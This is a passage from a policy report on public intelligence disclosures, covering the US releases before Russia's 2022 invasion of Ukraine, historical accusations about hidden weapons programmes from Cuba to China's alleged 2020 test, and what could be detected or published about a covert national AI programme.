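Annual surveys by the University of Texas at Austin show how much this trust depends on party. Busby, Nguyen and Slick (2026) report in *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* that 62 per cent of Americans in 2024 considered the agencies vital to protecting the country. Among Democrats, the figure rose after Biden's election and stayed between 69 and 73 per cent throughout his presidency. Among Republicans, it ranged from 51 to 67 per cent. More than seven in ten people who approved of Biden called the agencies vital, compared with about half of those who disapproved. A change of president can therefore change who trusts the agencies, even if their work stays the same.

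In the mid-February YouGov poll, 53 per cent of Republicans expected an invasion, against 48 per cent of Democrats. Republicans had less regard for the intelligence agencies but were, if anything, slightly more likely to expect the war, so many people were probably judging by the troops on the news or by what they already thought of Putin.

The Texas surveys also found that 80 per cent of Americans in 2024 rated the agencies effective at discovering hostile governments' plans, according to the university's own summary, the Intelligence Studies Project's *2023-2024 Public Attitudes on US Intelligence* (2025). People who hold that view can still suspect a president of publishing only the discoveries that suit him.

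### From public opinion to government decisions

This research cannot explain why a government accepted or rejected the American warning. Ministers in Paris and Berlin had classified briefings, advice from their own services, and their own reasons for wanting diplomacy to work. Polls might still have influenced them by showing what voters would tolerate. A chancellor who read ECFR's results would have learned that Germans expected a war and did not want to make sacrifices to stop it, but the poll cannot show whether this influenced anyone in his office.

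In the four countries in Chaudoin and Lim's experiment, public trust in the United States did not match how governments voted when the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion in 2022. Indians trusted the United States most, at 68 out of 100, followed by South Africans at 53, and both governments abstained. Indonesians and Turks trusted it least, yet their governments voted for the condemnation, and Turkey also supplied Ukraine with drones. The votes came two years before the survey, and four countries are too few to establish a pattern.

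## What did the disclosures achieve?

Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, so the disclosures did not "stop a war", which Sullivan had given as their purpose. They had more success in undermining Russia's excuses for invading. Governments that supported Ukraine also reacted far faster than they had over Crimea in 2014, but for several reasons, and the published intelligence may not have been the main one.

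### Deterring the invasion

To explain why deterrence failed, Jones distinguishes two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by punishment means threatening to harm the attacker in response, and deterrence by denial means convincing him that the attack will fail. With military force ruled out, the main punishment was sanctions, which Putin believed Russia could withstand. Publishing the war plan was a step towards denial, because it took away some of the surprise.

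However, a warning makes an attack harder only if the defender acts on it. Ukraine did not declare martial law until the attack had begun, and it left the north thinly defended. Putin could see this, so he had little reason to think the American releases had weakened his plan.

Riemer (2022), in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, goes further, arguing that the releases showed the West was unwilling to fight. He reasons that Western governments that meant to defend Ukraine themselves would have protected their best sources for use in the war. He concludes that deterrence was apparently not their aim, but this is hard to reconcile with what Sullivan said at the time.

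Riemer also considers the charge that publicity left Putin no choice but to invade, and finds it unconvincing. If Putin was bluffing, the American warnings made his bluff more believable, and he could have used it to win concessions. If he was determined to invade, his international image was not his main concern. Riemer allows that the releases may have hastened the attack, but also says they bought Ukraine time.

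American officials claim the disclosures delayed the invasion. "We know it bought at least a week," Kirby told Calabresi. But a week is roughly the gap between 16 February, the date officials had forecast, and the actual invasion. If the forecast was wrong, there was no delay. Proving a delay would require evidence that Putin had chosen an earlier date and that he changed it because of the publicity, and officials have not published evidence of either.

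### Denying a pretext

Russia did stage an excuse for war. On 18 February, the day of the explosion in Donetsk, the leaders of the two separatist regions announced that they were evacuating civilians to Russia because Ukraine was about to attack. Open-source researchers found from the video files' metadata that the leaders had recorded their announcements two days earlier. On 24 February Putin said he was answering the separatists' request for help and protecting people from "genocide". He also invoked the right of self-defence in the UN Charter.

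Hardly any government accepted Russia's pretext. When the UN General Assembly condemned the invasion on 2 March, only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria voted with Russia. Calabresi argues that the pretext gave Moscow no diplomatic cover because the White House had already warned people to expect one. That is plausible, but the pretext was also weak, and governments might have rejected it even without a warning. UN monitors in eastern Ukraine had reported nothing resembling genocide, and an explosion in Donetsk could not explain an armoured column driving towards Kyiv.

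It is also unclear whether the warnings stopped any of the plots. According to Riemer, exposing the plans to create a pretext and replace the government in Kyiv seems to have led Russia to cancel or at least change them. Huminski says more cautiously that the warnings may have prevented some provocations. Calabresi writes that "the Russians ran the false-flag play anyway." These accounts may describe different plots, since the explosion happened but the film with actors and corpses never appeared. The film's absence is weak evidence of success, because Price had called it only one of Russia's options. Russia still tried to replace the Ukrainian government by sending an army.

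The releases may have had smaller effects inside Russia. Huminski believes they forced the Kremlin to keep inventing new justifications, which took time and energy and gained it little in the West. According to Jones, American intercepts showed that Russian intelligence and military officers were disturbed to see their plans in public and doubted their own security. The intercepts are more direct evidence than most, though they again come from the agencies that ran the campaign. Riemer suggests that the reported arrests of senior Russian intelligence officials in March 2022 may also be a sign of distrust. But the war was going badly by then, and Putin had other reasons to be angry with his spies.

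### How fast Ukraine's supporters acted

In 2014 the European Union responded to the annexation of Crimea with travel bans and asset freezes on individuals. It did not restrict Russian banks, oil technology or arms sales until the end of July, more than four months after the annexation and two weeks after a Russian-made missile shot down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine.

In 2022 the same steps took days. Germany halted approval of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline on 22 February, after Putin recognised the separatist regions. The EU adopted broad restrictions on Russian finance, energy, aviation and technology on the 25th, the day after the invasion began. On the 26th the United States, Canada, Britain and their main European partners announced that they would cut selected Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system for international payments, and stop the Russian central bank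 from using its reserves. These measures eventually froze about $300 billion, nearly half of the bank's reserves.

Weapons moved quickly too. Jones cites a New York Times report of 6 March with a headline figure of 17,000 anti-tank weapons in six days. Germany, which had a policy of not sending weapons to war zones, promised 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles on 26 February. The next day the EU agreed for the first time to pay for arms deliveries to a country at war.

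The vote on 2 March was also more one-sided than the one on Crimea. In 2014, 100 states supported Ukraine's territorial integrity, 11 voted against and 58 abstained. In 2022, 141 voted to condemn the invasion and demand a Russian withdrawal, five voted against and 35 abstained. Brazil, Argentina and Egypt, which had abstained in 2014, voted in favour.

But China, India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Vietnam, Algeria and South Africa abstained, as they had over Crimea. China and India alone have more than a third of the world's population. Support also shrank when the proposal had more serious consequences. On 7 April the Assembly voted to suspend Russia from the UN Human Rights Council by 93 votes to 24, with 58 abstentions. Brazil, Egypt, Indonesia and Mexico abstained this time, and China voted against.

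Huminski judges the campaign much less successful outside the West. He considers this a real loss in the cases of China and India, whose good relations with Moscow gave their views weight. He notes that checks by open-source researchers, which helped persuade Western audiences, mattered far less elsewhere. People who already distrusted Washington could dismiss groups like Bellingcat as CIA fronts.

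The vote is weak evidence of whether anyone had believed the warnings, because by 2 March governments did not need intelligence to know that Russia had invaded Ukraine. They were deciding whether to condemn the invasion, and a government that was sure of the facts could still abstain to protect its trade or arms supplies.

### Did the releases cause the unity?

Riemer thinks the releases played a large part in the Western response. In his view, a steady flow of assessments made it clear that Putin was the aggressor, so the West could quickly form a broad front and accept sanctions that hurt its own economies. Burns has said that allied leaders told him the credibility of American intelligence "helped cement the solidarity of the Alliance". Huminski believes the effort at least laid the foundation for a faster response, but accepts that nobody can prove what would have happened without it.

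RUSI said "questions need to be asked" about how effective the prebuttals had been. Riemer concedes that the contribution of public intelligence may never be known. Huminski and Jones mostly treat the public releases and private briefings as one effort, so their praise doesn't show how much publication added.

The three rival explanations for the unity are the shock of the invasion, months of private planning and Ukraine's resistance. The behaviour of Germany and Switzerland supports the first. Germany's intelligence chief had doubted the American warning to the end, so belief in it cannot explain why, within days, Berlin dropped its arms policy and announced a €100 billion fund for its own forces. Switzerland is neutral and outside NATO, so its ministers had not sat through Haines's briefings, but it still adopted the EU's sanctions on 28 February.

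Private planning explains some of the speed. Legal rules for banks, aircraft parts and semiconductors take time to write, so the EU could adopt its package on 25 February only because officials had prepared much of it during the winter. The agreement to plan despite disagreement made this possible. It came out of classified briefings and telephone calls, most of which took place before the releases became frequent in January.

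Ukraine's resistance probably explains why governments went further. The sanctions on Russia's central bank, the most severe of the early measures, came after Kyiv had held out for three days. Governments would have had less reason to rush weapons to an army that had already collapsed, or to accept high energy prices for a cause that looked lost. This is an inference from the timing, and some officials may have discussed the bank's reserves earlier.

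The comparison with 2014 seems to favour disclosure only weakly, because the 2022 invasion was also much more violent. Dylan and Maguire describe the public exposures of Russian actions in 2014 as fairly limited, but Russia also seized Crimea with little bloodshed that year, whereas in 2022 it bombed cities across Ukraine. Even in 2014, the EU adopted its heavier sanctions after a shock, the shooting down of flight MH17.

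Belief in the warning affected how much governments helped Ukraine before the invasion. Britain believed it and began flying anti-tank missiles to Ukraine in mid-January. Germany was not convinced and offered 5,000 helmets later that month, though its arms policy explains some of the difference. The United States also believed the warning but still refused to give Ukraine heavier weapons.

Better evidence could distinguish between these explanations. Dated drafts of the sanctions would show what officials had ready by 23 February and what they added afterwards. Cabinet minutes would show whether ministers cited the published intelligence, a private briefing or the pictures from Kyiv. Britain normally opens such papers after 20 years and Germany after 30. Until then, researchers could search parliamentary debates from late February for references to the releases, and compare NATO members with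 countries that had seen only the public material.

On present evidence, the invasion did most to create the will to act, private planning made the response fast, and Ukraine's survival made it larger. Publishing the intelligence probably helped by leaving Russia's defenders in the West with little to say in the first days, when confusion might have slowed the response.

### Warnings that defeat themselves

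If the releases had persuaded Putin to send his troops home, the American forecast would have looked like a false alarm. Nilsson (2025) explains in *Intelligence and Strategic Communication*, a report for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, that successful deterrence often results in a "non-event", and that outsiders can rarely see why the adversary held back. The publicly known cases are therefore more often failures.

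A simple calculation shows how much depends on the observer's assumptions. Let *q* be the probability that a warning is true, meaning that the adversary really plans to attack, and let *d* be the probability that publication makes such an adversary give up. If no attack follows, the probability that the warning was true is:

*qd* / (*qd* + (1 − *q*))

If an agency's warnings are right nine times in ten and no attack follows one of them, an observer who thinks publication stops half of all planned attacks should still be 82 per cent sure that the warning was true. With the same evidence, an observer who thinks publication stops one in twenty should be only 31 per cent sure.

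The Ukraine case suggests that publicity rarely stops a determined leader. The more people learn from that case, the less they should believe a government that publishes a warning and then, when nothing happens, says it deterred the threat.

The Russian build-up of spring 2021 shows how hard it is to tell whether diplomacy prevented an attack or none was coming. Ukrainian sources put the force at up to 80,000 troops, and Blinken publicly called it the largest concentration on Ukraine's borders since 2014. After Biden offered Putin a summit, Russia announced that its exercises were over. Diplomacy may have defused the crisis, but Putin may never have meant to attack and may only have wanted the meeting with Biden, which took place in Geneva in June. The exercise may also have been a rehearsal that ended on schedule.

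Russia had left equipment near the border and added to it in the autumn, which weakened the first explanation. If diplomacy achieved anything in April, it gained only a few months. Public evidence still can't show whether Putin had planned to attack that spring.

A government can reduce this problem by publishing evidence that would remain valid if the attack were cancelled. Photographs of field hospitals, bridging equipment and fuel depots near a border, for example, would still show outsiders that the preparations were real if the army went home. Predicting a particular date makes the problem worse, because the date can be wrong even when the warning is right.

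### Uses after the invasion

American officials concluded that the method worked and used it much more often. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had once received one or two requests a month to lower the classification of intelligence. By early 2024, Calabresi reports, it sometimes received many more than that in a day, although some were for private sharing. Britain's Ministry of Defence began publishing updates on the war nearly every day. According to Huminski, the ministry had planned a temporary service, but ministers and journalists wanted more and it had to add staff.

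Most of the cases in this table come from Calabresi, and Jones adds detail about the Chinese one.

| Date | What the Americans released | What they wanted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022, again in 2023 | China was considering sending Russia weapons and ammunition | Stop the transfer and alert allies | Officials claimed success |
| August 2022 | China might fire missiles in the Taiwan Strait in response to Nancy Pelosi's visit | Reduce the shock of any retaliation | China fired missiles |
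| 2022–23 | North Korea was preparing to arm Russia | Stop the transfers | The releases failed to stop them |
| September 2023 | Serbia was massing tanks and artillery near Kosovo | Make Serbia pull back | Serbia began withdrawing within days |
| December 2023 | Iran had given the Houthis in Yemen drones and cruise missiles | Press Iran to stop | Iran had not stopped by February 2024 |

China is the case where success would matter most and is hardest to confirm. The warnings first went privately to NATO and Asian allies and soon reached the press. In July 2023 Jon Finer, Sullivan's deputy, said that disclosures had deterred Russian arms deals with China and Iran. Beijing denied that it planned to send weapons, and it had good reasons not to send them, including its trade with Europe and the threat of American sanctions. The claim about Iran is harder to accept because Russia was firing Iranian-designed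 Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities from the autumn of 2022. Any deal that Washington prevented must have been for something else.

Serbia looks like the clearest success. A White House expert learned of the build-up on 27 September, and two days later Kirby gave reporters details of the troops and heavy weapons. News coverage rose, European governments applied pressure and Britain sent more soldiers to Kosovo. Serbia was much less able than Russia to resist this pressure, and NATO already had troops in Kosovo, so Serbia faced a military threat as well as a diplomatic one. But officials knew only that Serbia "could be preparing" an invasion. If it never was, the release embarrassed a government into ending a show of force, which is useful but easier than stopping an invasion.

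The Taiwan release had a more modest aim. American officials wanted to make the missiles less alarming when they came, not to stop them. The forecast was correct, but Calabresi reports no attempt to measure whether it reduced alarm.

*Public Intelligence in Public Diplomacy* (Lóránt, 2025) contrasts the systematic, pre-emptive releases about Ukraine with the quick response to the Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in early 2023. Americans could see the balloon before their government had explained it, and China said it was a weather airship that had blown off course. After an American fighter shot it down on 4 February, the State Department said that it had carried equipment for collecting signals and belonged to a fleet that had flown over more than 40 countries. The public could see the balloon but had to take the government's word about the fleet. There was no future attack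 to deter, so the disclosure could not make itself look wrong by preventing one.

Lóránt says the intelligence agencies have since written the practice into a formal rule, Intelligence Community Directive 405. Jones describes eight principles that the Biden administration also adopted. Among other things, a release had to work alongside other tools of national power and contain information that open sources did not.

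Formal rules do not mean governments will publish intelligence constantly. Jones concludes that the pace and extent of the releases before the invasion will probably not become the "new normal", because the agencies worry about exposing their sources and methods. He quotes Burns, who expected the practice to continue "if we make it the exception, not the rule". Huminski thinks the releases are unlikely to be a one-off. If China prepared to invade Taiwan, he expects Washington to warn Beijing and its regional allies privately and then publish some of the intelligence. He doubts this would stop Beijing, and thinks its main purpose would be to win the allies' support.

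## How have public claims about hidden weapons programmes fared?

A Chinese fleet gathering to invade Taiwan would be as easy to see as the Russian army was in early 2022, but a secret AI project would be more like a hidden weapons programme. The accused government can deny that the programme exists, and outsiders may have nothing visible to check. Governments have publicly made such accusations for more than sixty years, and the six cases below are among the best known.

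### Missiles in Cuba, a reactor in Syria

On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed launch sites for Soviet medium-range missiles in Cuba. Moscow had assured Washington that it was sending the island only defensive weapons. Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, along with a naval "quarantine" to stop further deliveries. Three days later, at the UN Security Council, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, asked his Soviet counterpart, Valerian Zorin, for a yes or no answer on whether the missiles were there. Zorin refused to answer, and Stevenson showed the council enlarged photographs of the sites.

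Stevenson had a credibility problem of his own. During the American-backed Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961, he had shown the UN a picture of a bomber that he believed belonged to Cuban defectors, but the CIA had painted it to look Cuban. Zorin reminded the council of this.

But the Americans had already shown the evidence to the governments that mattered most to them. Dylan and Maguire describe this private sharing as a way of winning public support for the quarantine. In Paris, before looking at the pictures, President Charles de Gaulle said he would take Kennedy's word. British newspapers were more sceptical, so the American embassy in London gave them photographs on 23 October. That day the Organization of American States endorsed the quarantine with no votes against. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles in return for an American promise not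 to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw missiles from Turkey. Fidel Castro would not let UN inspectors in, so American ships and aircraft counted the missiles as they left.

The US claim in 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba was true, but it understated the danger. American photographs never showed whether the nuclear warheads had arrived, and Soviet veterans confirmed decades later that they had.

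The American case against Syria also relied on photographs. They showed a building at al-Kibar, in the eastern desert, that Israeli aircraft had destroyed on 6 September 2007. On 24 April 2008 American intelligence officials showed Congress and reporters a video that identified it as a nuclear reactor built with North Korean help. The video included pictures taken inside the building during construction, which the officials compared with North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. Unlike Powell on Iraq five years earlier, the officials distinguished between what they were confident about and what they were not. They said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor but only low confidence that Syria wanted it for weapons, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel.

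Syria denied everything. It allowed inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to visit the site once, in June 2008, after it had cleared the rubble and built a new building there. Their samples contained particles of processed uranium, which Syria blamed on the Israeli bombs. In 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to report Syria to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, and the council took no action. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the agency in 2008, had complained that Washington withheld the evidence and that Israel bombed the site before his inspectors could see it. The claim became public only after the best evidence for it was gone and the matter was no longer urgent.

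### Iraq's missing weapons

On 5 February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, showed the UN Security Council far more intelligence than anybody later showed the public about Ukraine. He accused Iraq of hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to revive its nuclear programme. He played intercepted conversations between Iraqi officers and displayed satellite pictures of what he called chemical weapons bunkers, along with drawings of lorries that supposedly served as mobile laboratories for making germ weapons. The drawings were based on the account of an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, whom the CIA had not yet interviewed.

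The recordings were real but ambiguous. American investigators later found that Iraqi officers had been trying to clear out any remnants of old weapons before inspectors came, and an order to do that sounds much like an order to hide them. Powell presented the recordings as evidence of hiding and told the council that his statements rested on "solid sources".

UN inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and could examine some of Powell's claims. On 14 February their chief, Hans Blix, said that the movements of munitions in one pair of photographs could have been routine. On 7 March ElBaradei reported that the aluminium tubes Powell had cited were probably not for making nuclear fuel, and that the documents behind a separate American and British claim about uranium from Niger were not authentic.

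Ten governments in central and eastern Europe issued a joint statement of support on the day of Powell's speech, and Britain was already committed. According to Dylan and Maguire, Washington also used its intelligence to lobby the Canadian prime minister, Jean Chrétien, and the French president, Jacques Chirac, but persuaded neither. The United States, Britain and Spain then stopped seeking a UN resolution authorising force, and the invasion began on 20 March. In 2004 the American-led search team reported that Iraq had no stockpiles and had destroyed its chemical weapons in 1991. Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had made up the laboratories. The damage to American credibility still affected NATO's discussions in 2021.

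### Iran's plant under a mountain

President Barack Obama, the British prime minister, Gordon Brown, and the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, jointly accused Iran of secretly building a uranium enrichment plant near the city of Qom. They made the accusation at the G20 summit in Pittsburgh on 25 September 2009. Enrichment produces fuel for reactors and, if taken further, material for bombs. The plant, called Fordow, was inside a mountain. The three leaders showed no photographs, but their officials had briefed the IAEA the day before.

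They hardly needed to prove that the plant existed, because Iran had admitted it. On 21 September it had written to the IAEA about a new enrichment plant, without saying where it was. American officials thought Iran had discovered that its secret was out. The argument was about why Iran was building the plant and whether it should have declared it sooner. Obama called the plant's size "inconsistent with a peaceful program". The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, which is too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb in about a year. Iran said the plant was a backup in case somebody bombed its main one, and that it had no duty to declare it until six months before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA disagreed with the second claim.

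IAEA inspectors visited Fordow a month later and confirmed the plant's existence and size. In November the agency's board voted 25 to 3 to censure Iran, with Russia and China voting in favour, and in June 2010 the Security Council imposed new sanctions. The exposure contributed to both decisions, but governments had been arguing about Iran's nuclear work since 2002, and the council had already imposed three rounds of sanctions. The exposure did not stop Iran from using the plant. Iran was enriching uranium there by early 2012, suspended enrichment there under an agreement reached in 2015, and resumed it in 2019, after the United States had left the agreement. In June 2025 the United States bombed the plant.

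### A missile's range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the State Department announced that Russia had tested one, but it did not name the missile or publish any evidence, and Russia denied the charge. A photograph of the missile would have done little to settle the dispute, which was about how far it could fly. Inspectors could not be sent because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. The only forum left was a commission of the treaty's members, which included both the United States and Russia.

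Washington publicly identified the missile as the 9M729 only in late 2017. A year later Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained how he thought Russia had disguised the tests. It had fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed in some circumstances, and shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Each set of tests looked permissible alone, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a range the treaty banned.

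NATO's foreign ministers declared Russia in violation on 4 December 2018, almost four and a half years after the public accusation. Belief in the accusation had been growing before then, partly because of the closed-door sharing that Seto credits. At their July 2018 summit, the allies had called a violation the "most plausible" explanation. In November the Dutch government said it could confirm the breach independently, which carried more weight than repeating the American finding would have.

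The politics also changed that October, when President Trump said he would leave the treaty. European governments that wanted to keep it now had a reason to back the accusation, since a united front might make Russia comply. On the day of their statement, the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. The date of NATO's endorsement is therefore a poor measure of when its members were convinced.

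The United States left the treaty in August 2019, which freed it to build the kind of weapon it had accused Russia of building. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in February 2026 that Russian violations had put his country at an "intolerable disadvantage". He added that American missiles of the formerly banned range were close to deployment, according to the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). The accusation has held up well. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at Ukraine, and a Ukrainian official said that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres.

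### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

In the same speech, DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament, a UN-backed body in Geneva, that China had carried out nuclear test explosions, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. An American report in 2019 had said only that China "probably" carried out tests or experiments related to nuclear weapons in 2018.

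DiNanno offered no evidence that day, although a former senior official said the information had been declassified, according to a CNN report carried by KION. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave details on 17 and 23 February. He said that a monitoring station at Makanchi, in Kazakhstan, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 seismic event at the Lop Nur test site in western China, and he called it a "probable explosion" based on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes. Associated Press' *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) also reports his complaint that China would not allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as the United States allows near its own site in Nevada.

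The Makanchi station belongs to the network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), so the CTBTO had the same recording. On 6 February, within hours of the speech, its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test explosion at the time in question, and that later analysis had not changed this (CTBTO, 2026). In a second statement, on 17 February, he said the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart" (CTBTO, 2026). He explained that the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These events were far smaller, so the data alone could not show what had caused them.

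The two statements do not contradict each other, since the network can record a tremor even if it cannot identify it as a nuclear test. But they gave each side something to quote. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published an 11 February interview in which a Chinese ambassador used the first statement to rebut the charge. Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, wonders why Floyd waited until the Americans gave details before mentioning the tremors.

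Outside experts have not settled the question. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a pattern that could fit an explosion but said small earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when only one good station has recorded them. It could not "confirm or refute" the allegation. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive in satellite images. No one has announced finding radioactive traces, which Osugi says would be direct evidence of a nuclear explosion.

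*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), from the German foreign policy institute SWP, gives more credence to Washington's claim. It calls the two signals explosions and suggests that the second was the cavity collapsing. The American estimate was of a blast that looked like 10 tons of TNT. If decoupling in rock reduces the apparent size by a factor of 20 to 40, the real explosion was 200 to 400 tons, too large for the kinds of experiment the treaty permits. But this calculation assumes the decoupling it is meant to support. NORSAR's estimate, as Osugi reports it, was 3 to 15 tonnes, which the same factors turn into 60 to 600 tonnes.

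The location is also uncertain. The coordinates Floyd gave for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, which does not fit an explosion followed by the collapse of its cavity, and Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site. However, locations of small events based on a single station are unreliable, so the coordinates may be wrong.

Washington repeatedly briefed its partners, including France and Britain. By 17 February no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the claim, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, from the Polish institute PISM. No ally has publicly endorsed it since. Even SWP, which wants Germany to take the possibility seriously, calls the evidence inconclusive. Yeaw acknowledged that some countries might not fully trust American assessments. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026), written before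 that spring's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, described the non-aligned states as "certain not to criticize China based on US claims". The non-aligned group's working paper condemned moves towards resuming tests, in language aimed at the United States.

China replied that Washington wanted a pretext to resume testing. It could cite Trump's October 2025 order to the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis", which DiNanno mentioned just before accusing China, although the energy secretary, Chris Wright, had said that such tests would not include nuclear explosions. DiNanno also used the speech, given the day after the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired, to argue that any new treaty must include China. Batool, in *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*, thinks the accusation can serve both as a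 pretext for testing and as an argument for including China. SWP, however, argues that the United States would lose most from a general return to testing, because its 1,054 past tests and superior simulations give it a lead that new tests would help China to close.

The treaty provides for consultations and on-site inspections in disputes like this one, but only once it is in force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China, the accuser and the accused. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that in 2025 the United States cast the only vote against a resolution supporting the treaty in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. Even if inspectors could go to Lop Nur, they would arrive more than six years after the event.

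The accusation has had some results, though not agreement about the facts. American officials had been holding confidential talks with China on the allegations, according to a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report relayed in the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *WSJ*. The Americans proposed radiation and seismic sensors and advance notice of missile launches, and expected another round of talks in October. On 30 September the United States set off conventional explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment to the kind of concealment alleged against China.

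### Four features compared

The table compares the cases on whether outsiders could check the evidence, whether several states made the accusation together, whether there was an inspectorate, and what the accuser stood to gain.

| Case | Could outsiders check? | Several states together? | Inspectorate | Accuser's gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, 1962 | Partly, from published photographs | No, though allies soon backed it | Cuba refused entry | Support for the quarantine | Widely believed; true |
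| Iraq, 2003 | Inspectors could check some of it | Yes, partly from shared sources | Yes, already in Iraq | Support for a war | Split the Security Council; false |
| Syria, 2008 | Partly, but the building was gone | No | Yes, one visit | Small | IAEA agreed in 2011 |
| Fordow, 2009 | Yes, after Iran's letter | Yes | Yes, there within about a month | Support for sanctions | Believed; plant confirmed, purpose disputed |
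| INF, 2014–18 | No | Only from 2018 | None since 2001 | Freedom to leave the treaty | Endorsed late; evidence supports it |
| China, 2026 | Only from faint seismic records | No | Exists but cannot inspect | Leverage for talks, a case for testing | Unresolved |

Inspectors with access seem to have helped most, and they helped find the truth whether or not it suited the accuser. At Fordow, they turned a Western accusation into a finding that Russia and China voted on. In Iraq, they undermined the accusation within weeks, but the war began anyway. In Syria, a single late visit left enough doubt for the dispute to last three more years. Fordow was a favourable case, though, because the IAEA already had inspectors in Iran and the Iranians had admitted to the plant.

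Joint accusations help when each state has its own evidence. Several governments supported the case Powell made in February 2003, but they were partly repeating one another. Britain's claims about mobile laboratories, like Powell's, relied on the defector Curveball, whose reports German intelligence had passed on.

The accuser gained something in every case, including those in which it was right, so a motive is poor evidence that a claim is false. It mainly gives the accused a way to avoid discussing the evidence. Motive matters more when nobody can check the evidence, because doubters have little else to judge by. The Chinese case fits this description better than the Cuban one, in which Kennedy also had a strong motive but could release photographs.

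Whether an accuser could point to a particular place may explain as much as any of the four features. Accusers could do so for the missiles in Cuba, the Syrian building and the Iranian plant. The claims about the 9M729's range and the tremor of June 2020 concerned past events, which left little for anyone to visit. Iraq's supposed laboratories were on lorries, so when inspectors failed to find them, the Americans could say the lorries had moved.

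Six cases cannot separate these explanations, because they differ in several ways at once. Nor can they show how often such claims succeed, because they are famous cases, mostly remembered because a war, a crisis or a treaty depended on them, and people remember the American and Western ones best. Less famous cases complicate the pattern. In August 1977 the Soviet Union, which Washington distrusted, told the Americans that South Africa was preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and Western pressure made South Africa abandon the site. In 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins known as "yellow rain" in south-east Asia. UN investigators could not confirm the accusation, and scientists argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings.

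In 1998, American intelligence agencies also wrongly suspected North Korea of hiding nuclear work at an underground site at Kumchang-ri. Newspapers reported the suspicion, and after months of negotiation North Korea let in an American team, which found a large, empty tunnel.

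## What could a government know and show about a covert AI programme?

The American team that entered the tunnel at Kumchang-ri could see that it was empty. Inspectors who entered a hall full of AI chips would learn less, because the chips look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Intelligence agencies are fairly good at finding large computing sites. To learn what a site is running, they usually need an informant, an intercepted message or a stolen file, and those are the sources they least want to expose.

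### The traces a programme leaves

A covert frontier AI programme would probably leave several of the traces in this table.

| Trace | What it can prove | How a state could hide it | Would publishing expose the source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply and cooling | A site uses a lot of electricity | Build inside a smelter or another heavy user of power | Hardly, if commercial satellites can see it |
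| Construction | Somebody is building a large site | Pass it off as ordinary industry or mining | Not with photographs; possibly with a contractor's report |
| Chip purchases and smuggling | A buyer has obtained chips | Shell companies, resellers, small shipments | Often, because few people know about a particular shipment |
| Movements of researchers | Skilled people have gathered or gone quiet | Keep them in their public jobs | Not with public records; yes with a colleague's report |
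| Intercepted messages | Orders, plans and purpose | Closed networks and face-to-face meetings | Usually |
| Stolen documents | Chip numbers, budgets, training records | Few copies, each slightly different | Usually |
| Queries to other firms' models | Somebody is copying a model's abilities | Proxies and pools of shared accounts | Not if the firm supplies its own logs, though it shows the copiers how it caught them |

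The evidence that is safe to publish mostly shows capability. Evidence of intent would more often cost an agency its source.

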